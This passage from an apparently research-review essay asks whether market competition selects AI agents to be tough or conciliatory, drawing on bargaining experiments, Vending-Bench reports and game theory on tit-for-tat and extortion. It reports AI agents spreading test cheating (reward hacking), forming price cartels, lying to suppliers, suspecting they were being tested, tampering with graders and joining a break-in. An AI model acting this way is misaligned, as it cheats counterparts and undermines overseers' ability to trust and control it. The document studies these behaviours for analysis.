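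### Training agents to bargain

The most direct evidence that selection can favor toughness comes from *Used Car Salesbots?* by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), who trained a small Qwen model to haggle over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal could always benefit both. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, the sale went through at the midpoint. The trained agent's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

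Training a buyer against an untrained seller shifted prices in the buyer's favor by about 45% of the surplus. Training a seller shifted them in the seller's favor by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. In the second case the average price was above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers agreed to deals that lost them money. The trained agents also became less honest, as rated by another AI on a five-point scale. Scores fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers.

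The researchers also trained one model to play both roles against itself. The trained pairs closed fewer deals than untrained ones and so lost up to 14% of the available gains. Prices mostly favored the seller instead of settling in the middle, a little like the hawk-dove experiment, where one group of students pressed and the other gave way. The offers became more aggressive but the messages stayed bland and pleasant, so a firm that judged its agent by its tone would not have noticed the change.

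This supports the premise that rewarding profit can select for tough bargaining, and the joint losses weren't enough to restore a fair split. However, the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so an overcharged buyer couldn't avoid the same seller next time. When negotiations failed, the two sides lost only that deal. Even the hawk-dove model predicts little yielding under those conditions, and the experiment can't show whether toughness would keep its advantage between firms that deal with each other for years.

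### Replacement and imitation

Markets can also select agents without retraining them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their standing instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged for each token, or fragment of text, that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned the payment rule or how they were doing.

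Under the fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Under the charges, it fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that worked through the problem got more answers right but wrote more text. One set of surviving instructions began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of that market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. In a control group where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy tended to rise, from 38% to 67%, so the rewording itself doesn't explain the fall.

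Selection was far stronger in the market that charged for text than in the earlier calculation. That market replaced about two of its 20 agents per round, so its population turned over roughly two and a half times. If accuracy approximates the share of accurate agents, a 10% advantage would have taken about 17 generations to produce the same drop.

Pilgrim and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for the premise that successful agents' traits pass to their successors, even if nobody plans it. Their agents never dealt with one another, so they could be neither tough nor conciliatory. But the experiment suggests that a trait can disappear because it accompanies something expensive. Patient negotiation takes more text than an ultimatum, so a firm trying to cut its computing bill might unintentionally lose its patient agents, while rewarding repeat orders might have the opposite effect,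 also unintentionally.

Imitation can spread behavior even faster. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

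Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Cheating spread from 11% of agents in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

The cheating spread by imitation rather than selection. The models didn't change, no agent went out of business, and cheating spread even when it rarely succeeded. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34% of the agents that saw one cheated. The habit also passed only weakly to successors. When the same agent moved on to a new problem, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first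 one's notes, the figure was 39%. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The study supports the idea that bad behavior can spread between agents in hours, at least among some models. But the behavior was breaking a rule to pass a test, which is different from being hard on a counterpart. Agents that copy their neighbors might also copy generosity.

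Selection doesn't always reduce generosity. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could give up resources to benefit others. Pilgrim and colleagues add that in each of ten generations, the top half of the agents survived and advised the newcomers. Populations of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. OpenAI's GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Google's Gemini populations were often below 60%.

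All three faced the same selection rule, so the result seems to have depended heavily on the dispositions they started with. But the experiment had no neutral control, so the changes may partly reflect how each model tends to rewrite strategies, whether or not the strategies work.

### What profit-only scoring rewards

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, is closer to a real business. A model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

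Many AI agents have used unscrupulous tactics. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel, steered competitors toward expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a large markup. In July, Reece (2026) relayed an account of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuading its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50. Once they agreed, Sol undercut them by charging $2.14. According to TechFeed, Sol finished that round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

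A price cartel is in one sense conciliatory, since its members agree not to fight a price war, but customers pay higher prices as a result. Scoring on profit alone rewarded Sol both for proposing such an agreement and for breaking it. The rivals that trusted the agreement were exploitable, but would have been less so if they had matched any price cut immediately.

Deception does not reliably distinguish winning models from losing ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol won three of four games and averaged $10,530, while the other two models averaged about $8,000. None of them colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has an interest in the result, offers a counterexample in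 Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). He credits GPT-5.5 with winning by clean tactics against a model that lied to suppliers and denied refunds.

The results of two Claude models give some support to the idea that softness hurts performance. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, and a post on Backlist gives weak resistance to adversarial agents as one of the reasons. Opus 4.8 had also largely given up its predecessors' deceptive negotiating. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 later came only twelfth. It haggled weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. But it also suspected throughout the year that it was being tested and that its trading partners were fake, so suspicion may explain its poor result as much as softness does.

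If competition were steadily removing softer dispositions, successive models should become more ruthless. Anthropic's models haven't followed that pattern. Opus 4.8 dropped much of the earlier deception, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Fable 5 was also the only model in its Arena games to start price-fixing. The later Opus 5.5 made no attempt to collude, though it still lied to suppliers and earned less than Opus 5 when running a machine alone.

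## The view that AI is selected to be agreeable

Unlike wild animals, AI agents are subject to selection by people, who decide which ones get built, sold and copied. If people mostly want AI that helps and pleases them, competition between developers might make it more agreeable instead of more ruthless. This is the main reply to Hendrycks's argument, but it is much stronger for how AI treats its users than for how it treats the other parties they deal with.

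### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants survive. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But dogs meet them too, and most breeds are friendly, because people have long killed dogs that attack humans or kept those dogs from breeding.

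Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Today's AI is fully domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 copied itself with small changes and competed in the wild.

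Boudry and Friederich deny that fierce competition between companies changes this. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed Pan Am's security failures, and the resulting costly settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and engineers poorly understand how it works. But breeders didn't understand genetics either, and although they had accidents, such as poisonous potato varieties, they didn't end up with selfish livestock.

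The argument predicts that AI will have the traits its selectors want, which need not include gentleness. An army that keeps only its deadliest drones has domesticated them in this sense, because it controls which designs continue.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that these traits will include submissiveness. It treats reinforcement learning as a faster version of market selection, because developers don't have to wait for customers to abandon a worse product. A model shaped this way has no drive to compete with its users, but it may encourage their delusions. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how strongly users reward submission.

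### What users reward

Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. OpenAI produced a clear example in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other rewards that had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

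Experiments have found the same preference. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

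Developers sometimes resist this preference. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. But many users missed the warmth of GPT-4o, and within days the company brought that model back for paying subscribers. So both users and developers select AI, and they sometimes want different things.

This is good evidence that approval shapes how models treat their users. It is weaker evidence about conciliation, because praising a user's plan does the user no immediate harm, while conceding on price immediately costs the principal money.

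### When helping people pays

People can also favor helpful AI by funding it or by restoring it after a failure. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* calculates how accurately people must target this support for helpful behavior to survive selection.

The model divides AI into lineages, such as one company's family of models. Each lineage consists of many units of computing power. In each generation, meaning one cycle of training and release, a unit either puts all its earnings into making more copies or gives up a fraction c of those earnings to provide a service to people. The paper calls units that provide the service "aligned". With probability p, a disaster such as a flaw in shared software hits every unit in the lineage at once. People then restore aligned units with probability s, their targeting accuracy, and the others with probability 1 − s.

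Suppose disasters happen in 2% of generations and helping reduces a unit's output by 10%. Suppose also that people never make mistakes and that no lineage can recover without them. A lineage with no helpful units dies out at the first disaster. One with only helpful units makes 10% fewer copies in every normal generation. The best lineage has a mix of helpful and unhelpful units.

Growth compounds, so the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run. If a share f of its units help, that average is p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf), plus a constant. It peaks at f = p/c, which is 20% here. Selection therefore favors lineages whose units help a fifth of the time, as a kind of insurance.

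Mistakes make the insurance less valuable, because people sometimes restore units that didn't help. The best share becomes p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1). At 95% accuracy it is about 15%, and at 90% it is about 8%. It reaches zero when s = ((1 − p)c + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p), or about 85.5%. Below that accuracy, selection favors no helping at all. The minimum is higher when disasters are rare or helping is expensive:

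| Chance of disaster | Helping costs 5% | Helping costs 10% | Helping costs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| **2%** | 78% | 86% | 92% |
| **5%** | 66% | 74% | 83% |

These figures assume that AI can't recover by itself. In the example with a 2% disaster rate and a 10% penalty for helping, helping stops being an advantage once a lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide, no matter how accurate people are.

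Regular funding works better than rescue after a disaster. Suppose helping uses a fraction c of a unit's normal output, and people give each unit they favor a bonus worth a fraction B of that output. If they judge correctly whether a unit helps with probability s, selection favors helping all the time when (2s − 1)B is at least c. For example, if helping uses 10% of output, a 20% bonus is enough even when people are only 75% accurate. Customers who keep paying for agents that serve them well provide this kind of bonus, so commercial AI may not need near-perfect judges.

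Somebody still has to judge the AI, and that takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, selection in the model favors people who leave the judging to others, until nobody does it. A firm has a private reason to check whether its purchasing agent saves it money, but much less reason to check whether the agent treats suppliers well.

When people judge imperfectly, harsh penalties in the model can favor AI that only appears helpful or that evades control.

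### The dispute over whether people stay in control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. But they doubt that people breeding AI can stay in control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, breeding has made livestock easier to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which also makes it better at deceiving people and escaping. Any gap in control would then favor the systems best able to exploit it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

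Boudry responded in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and in a commentary in the journal that had published the paper. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought it was further off than his critics suggested. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behavior, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions.

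Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years. He argued that AI deception is only apparent, because a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

The comparison with dogs overlooks that an AI, unlike a dog, can study the test used to select it. The coevolution paper describes a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system grading them. About 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Boudry and Friederich had anticipated that an AI might hide its selfishness from its selectors, but objected that to do so it would already have to be selfish. That is a fair objection to the claim that evolution creates selfishness, but it doesn't make the tests more reliable.

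Boudry's point about deception also fits poorly with the GPT-4o episode. Even if a model stops changing after its release, users' ratings still influence how developers train the next version. If flattering answers earn better ratings, flattery can spread whether or not the model has interests of its own.

How close AI is to evolving without human control remains unsettled. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI could become selfish and aggressive if it escaped human control. Their argument would then give no reason to expect agreeable agents.

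### Pleasant to the customer, hard on the seller

Even complete human control wouldn't guarantee conciliatory AI, since a company may want an agent that obeys its staff but pressures its suppliers. Boudry and Friederich themselves cite pit bull terriers and Rottweilers, some of which people have bred to be vicious toward other animals or strangers but not toward their owners. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, argues that governments may want killer robots, but not ones that turn on their makers.

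The comparison with aviation is also weaker here. Passengers want safe aircraft because they are on board, whereas a soft purchasing agent benefits the seller. A closer comparison might be a heavy car, which protects its own passengers but does more damage to the other vehicle in a crash.

The coevolution model supports the same conclusion. In this model, helping is never advantageous when s is 1/2, meaning that helpful units are no more likely than others to get support, even if their help benefits everyone. When a buyer's agent makes concessions, the seller gains, but the buyer decides whether to keep the agent. For conciliatory agents to spread, concessions would therefore need to benefit the buyer, such as through more completed deals, or sellers would need to influence which agents spread.

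An AI that pleases its user by always taking their side may make them less conciliatory and worsen their conflicts with other people. In Cheng's experiments, people who talked to the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

One reply is that training might not separate the two kinds of agreeableness. A chat model learns to satisfy whoever is writing to it. In a negotiation, that is usually the counterpart, and the principal's wishes may appear only in the initial instructions. The habit of pleasing users could carry over to counterparts. This would fit the Salesforce researchers' view that agreeableness cost their AI car sellers money.

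A standard formula from evolutionary genetics shows how strong the link between pleasing users and yielding to counterparts would have to be for yielding to increase. Let a be the strength of selection for pleasing users, b the strength of selection against yielding, and r the inherited correlation between the two traits. If both traits vary equally, yielding changes by ra − b per generation, so it increases only if r is greater than b/a. For example, if selection for pleasing users is twice as strong as selection against yielding, r must be above 0.5.

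Correlations that high do occur between some traits. Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and the amount of text across 1,751 agents in the simulated market where charging for text reduced accuracy. The correlation was still 0.78 in the group without selection, so the link came from the underlying model. They also cite research in which training models on insecure code made them misbehave much more broadly. A narrow change in training can therefore have wide effects, but neither result concerns flattery or concessions.

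The bargaining experiments suggest a weaker link. In Miceli-Barone's experiment, training for profit made offers more aggressive but left the messages pleasant, and in Takenami's, agreeable buyers were not significantly easier to sway. On Vending-Bench, several Claude models lied to suppliers while working for their simulated owners. Tone, at least, seems easy to separate from bargaining behavior. But Miceli-Barone's training also reduced honesty, so developers who make an agent tougher may change other traits. Similarly, dogs bred for aggression sometimes endanger their owners.

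None of these experiments tested whether models that flatter their users more also concede more to counterparts. The answer would matter most for general-purpose models. If developers train a model mainly on users' ratings and firms rarely check the prices it negotiates, b is small, and conceding could survive as a side effect of pleasing users. If a firm trains or chooses its agent for the prices it negotiates, b is large, and the concessions might disappear even if the two traits are closely linked.

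## The view that conditional conciliation can hold its own

An agent that always yields can lose every encounter with a determined exploiter, while one that yields conditionally loses at first and then resists. The conditional agent still gets the full benefit of cooperation from any counterpart willing to cooperate. People who hold this view therefore expect competition to remove agents that always yield, but not those that yield conditionally.

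The difference is easy to see in nine rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual 3 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. A program that always cooperates scores nothing against a constant defector, which scores 45. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round, because from then on it copies the defector. It gets 1 point in each of the other eight and finishes with 8 to the defector's 13. The row program's totals are:

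| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 27 | 27 | 8 |
| **Always defect** | 45 | 13 | 9 |

A lone defector among tit-for-tat programs scores 13 points per match, while the tit-for-tat programs score 27 with each other. Tit-for-tat can also spread from a small minority. If a fraction x of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat averages 8 + 19x points per match and defectors average 9 + 4x, so tit-for-tat does better once x exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. Unconditional cooperators do worse than defectors whatever their share of the population.

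### Axelrod's tournaments

These totals help explain why tit-for-tat won the first of Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any partner. It scored well with the many programs willing to cooperate, and the rest gained little from it. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the tournament as a primer on how to play the game, and most entrants were experts in game theory.

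He then held a second tournament, which drew 63 programs, some from readers of computer hobby magazines. The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won, but not how long the matches would last. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again. Axelrod thought it won because it never defected first, retaliated promptly, forgave, didn't try to outdo its partner, and was simple enough for others to understand.

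In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats, so its original victory was likely but not certain. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It mostly played tit-for-tat, but it tried to break out of cycles of retaliation and stopped cooperating with partners that seemed random or hostile.

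Tit-for-tat also benefited from cooperative opponents, since the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer programs, it didn't make the top 16. Most of the leaders were programs that computers had trained for the game. They cooperated strongly with one another but seemed to exploit weaker programs. This counts against the view that the best policy is never to take advantage of others. It counts less against conditional conciliation, because the leaders still cooperated in at least 70% of their moves. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that language models also tend to cooperate first, retaliate and forgive in such tournaments.

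### How often agents must meet

Reciprocity works only if the two sides are likely enough to meet again. Let w be the continuation probability, the chance of another round after each one. Two tit-for-tat programs expect 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A constant defector gets 5 from tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Defecting doesn't pay if

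3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

A partner could instead alternate between defecting and cooperating. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move, so the alternator gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). This is no better than steady cooperation if 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. Because tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move, a partner that can't gain from constant defection or alternation can't gain from any other pattern either.

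These requirements are modest. With w at 2/3, a match lasts three rounds on average. The rules of Axelrod's second tournament put w at about 0.997, far above the minimum.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose two copies are cooperating and one defects by accident, perhaps because a payment arrives late. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake happens, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting for 1 point each. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, the pair eventually spends equal time in all four combinations of moves and averages 2.25, no matter how rare mistakes are.

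Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving a share q of defections at random. If q is one-third, a quarrel between two copies ends after two retaliations on average. But forgiveness also lowers the expected penalty for a partner that defects on purpose.

A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points in the first round, getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round it loses 3 points if the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. Defecting once therefore raises its expected score if 2 is more than 3(1 − q), which is true when q is above 1/3. Constant defection averages 5q + (1 − q) points per round, which exceeds 3 when q is above 1/2.

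In the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave a general formula for how often an agent can safely forgive defections in a very long match. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The highest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent can safely forgive at most one defection in three.

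Above the limit, the partner's best policy changes from cooperating to alternating, and then to defecting all the time:

| Share of defections forgiven | Partner's average if it always cooperates | If it alternates | If it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| **1/3** | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| **1/2** | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |
| **3/4** | 3 | 3.63 | 4 |
| **1** | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A player that forgives half of all defections averages only 2 points against an alternator. Similarly, a buyer that overlooks every second late delivery gives its suppliers a reason to be late regularly. Forgiving exactly one-third of defections still does not deter the alternator, so it is wiser to forgive slightly less.

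The limit on forgiveness is lower for agents that are less likely to meet the same counterpart again, because retaliation is possible only if there is another round. If w is the probability of another round, the limit is 1 − 2/(3w), which is 26% when w is 0.9 and zero when w is 2/3.

Tournament results give forgiveness mixed support. When Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's programs with a later set in an error-free tournament, generous tit-for-tat with q at about one-third came third and tit-for-tat fourth. They also reran the original tournament with a 1% chance of error per move. Tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten, as expected, but the winner cooperated in only 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat and 65% for the average program. The test was somewhat unfair because entrants hadn't designed their programs for errors, but it suggests that wariness as well as forgiveness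 can succeed when communication is unreliable.

### Extortion

A program can also exploit its partner without defecting all the time. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes "extortionate" strategies that cooperate just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, while keeping most of the gain, meaning the points above the 1 per round that each side gets from mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 3 ensures that its average gain is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

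It does this by choosing its next move at random, with probabilities that depend on the last round:

| Last round | Extortioner's gain | Partner's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × partner's | Chance extortioner cooperates next | Change in its cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
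| **Only the partner cooperated** | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its previous move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. This difference is always 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Over a long match the differences must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The fourth column must then average zero too, so the extortioner gains three times as much as its partner.

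Press and Dyson proved the result by making a determinant equal zero, so they called the whole family "zero-determinant" strategies. Tit-for-tat is one of them, with a factor of 1.

If a partner never cooperates with this extortioner, each gets 1 point per round. If the partner cooperates at random half the time, it averages 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. A partner that looks only at its own score will therefore learn to cooperate fully, even though each gain in its score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated ten such learners against an extortioner with a factor of 5. All ten ended up cooperating fully, averaging 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94.

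A partner that realizes the extortioner might change its strategy can also refuse to cooperate, accepting a lower payoff until it gets better terms. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

Reinforcement learning often trains AI agents to raise their own reward, much as these learners do. Training an agent against fixed extortioners could therefore make it concede to them, even if its developers never wanted a conciliatory agent.

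### Why generous strategies replace extortioners

Extortion scores well only against partners that give in. Two extortioners end up defecting and get 1 point each. An extortioner and tit-for-tat also get 1 point each, because the extortioner makes its gain above 1 point three times its partner's, while tit-for-tat makes the two gains equal, and both can hold only if the gains are zero.

Unconditional cooperators do give in to extortioners, and the result resembles the hawk-dove game. When the two types meet, the extortioner averages 3.73 and the cooperator 1.91. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two extortioners get 1 each. Each type therefore does better than the other when it is rare, and a population of only these two types would settle at four-ninths extortioners.

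Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined a "generous" branch of the same family. A generous strategy cooperates fully with a cooperative partner. If cooperation breaks down, it accepts a larger loss than its partner does, compared with the 3 points both could have had. Suppose a generous program keeps its partner's loss at two-thirds of its own. With the usual payoffs, the row player's averages are:

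| | Against the extortioner | Against the generous program |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 1.86 |
| **Generous program** | 1.29 | 3 |

The extortioner beats the generous program in every match, 1.86 to 1.29. But the generous program earns more than the extortioner does against either opponent, whether an extortioner or another generous program, so it takes over when selection is based on total points.

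Stewart and Plotkin proved a broader version for a simpler set of payoffs. In any population of more than two, a generous strategy can replace any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't cooperate fully with copies of itself. They also simulated evolution among all strategies that depend only on the previous round. Except in very small populations, the players spent over 100 times longer near the most durable generous strategies than expected by chance.

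But these strategies aren't very forgiving. In a large population, a partner that causes a loss must lose at least about half as much as the generous player does. The program in the example cooperates only 8% of the time after a partner takes advantage of it, and 15% of the time after both defect.

Extortioners do well in the smallest populations, where beating the opponent matters more than earning points elsewhere. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution but can help cooperation get started. A cooperator gets nothing from constant defectors, but it earns more against extortioners than they earn against each other.

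Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) point out in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* that extortion can last longer if one side adapts more slowly than the other. This could happen between buyers' and sellers' agents. If a firm adjusts its purchasing agent every night to improve its results, and a supplier leaves an extortionate agent unchanged for a year, the firm's agent is the one likely to give in.

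### Extortion against people

Hilbe and colleagues also had 60 students play 60 rounds each against extortionate or generous programs, without telling them they were facing a computer. The extortioners outscored their human partners, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with the generous programs 68% of the time and with the extortioners only 34%. A third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated in the last ten rounds. By cooperating less with the stronger extortioner, people cost the program about 2.6 cents for every cent they lost themselves.

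People resisted extortion less when they knew their opponent was a program and had time to learn. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) varied both conditions among 256 students. When the students knew they faced a program and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. Extortion didn't beat generosity if either condition was missing. The researchers suggest that people demand less fairness from machines. If so, people in a long relationship with an openly artificial extortioner would probably resist it less than the first experiment suggests.

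Extortion is also profitable when someone rewards winning itself. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who played like extortioners outscored their partners but earned less than generous players. They earned more than generous players only when the researchers added a €10 bonus for outscoring the partner. A developer that ranks agents by head-to-head wins creates a similar incentive.

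Power has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a partner. Players who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 cents to 16.1. A large customer with many possible suppliers has much the same advantage.

Observability can help extortioners too. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) used a game in which only one side could profit from cheating, and changed the pairings every round. When partners saw only a player's last move, none of the 27 players in the stronger role earned more than full cooperation would have given them. When partners saw the player's overall record, 10 of 29 did, and 17 of 29 did in a version where players chose their strategies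 in advance. In that version, the most common choice was to cooperate 75% of the time. Partners apparently tolerate a counterpart who cooperates often enough, so a public record can protect agents from constant cheating but still leave them open to milder exploitation.

People may even prefer extortioners to bargain for them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes groups that had to reach a shared target through elected representatives. Voters favored representatives who got other groups to contribute while holding back their own group's share. A company might likewise choose an extortionate AI agent, even if generous agents would earn more in the long run.

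### Where the defense fails

A known end point undermines reciprocity. In the nine-round match, a program that plays tit-for-tat but defects in the last round scores 29 against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat scores 27 against itself. Once everyone defects in round nine, defecting in round eight also raises a program's score, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Axelrod avoided this in his second tournament by hiding the length of the matches. A supply contract with a fixed final delivery has the same problem unless both sides expect to renew it.

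Retaliation doesn't deter defection when two agents are unlikely to meet again. If the chance of another round is 40%, two tit-for-tat programs average 5 points each in total, while a program that always defects against tit-for-tat averages 5.67.

False identities have the same effect even when meetings are frequent. If a defector returns under a new name every round, tit-for-tat treats it as a stranger and cooperates each time. Tit-for-tat then loses 45 to 0 over nine rounds, exactly as an unconditional cooperator would. Software agents can often change names easily. Defecting first against strangers would limit the loss but would also start quarrels with honest newcomers.

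Unconditional cooperators can build up by chance among tit-for-tat programs, as doves do among retaliators, and leave the population less able to resist defectors. In nine-round matches, a defector can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed 14/32 of the population, or about 44%. But reciprocity is more robust here than retaliation was in the hawk-dove game. Hawks hurt retaliators more than they hurt doves, whereas tit-for-tat gets 8 points in a match against a defector and an unconditional cooperator gets none. Defectors therefore reduce the unconditional cooperators faster than the reciprocators, and once the unconditional cooperators are gone, tit-for-tat can recover if it still makes up more than one-fifteenth of the population.

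## Does a known soft disposition invite pressure or concessions?

Tit-for-tat responds to bad treatment only after it has happened. A counterpart that already knows an agent is soft can decide in advance whether to press harder or be soft in return. Which works better depends on what the two sides are competing over and how well each can judge the other's disposition.

### The driver who always swerves

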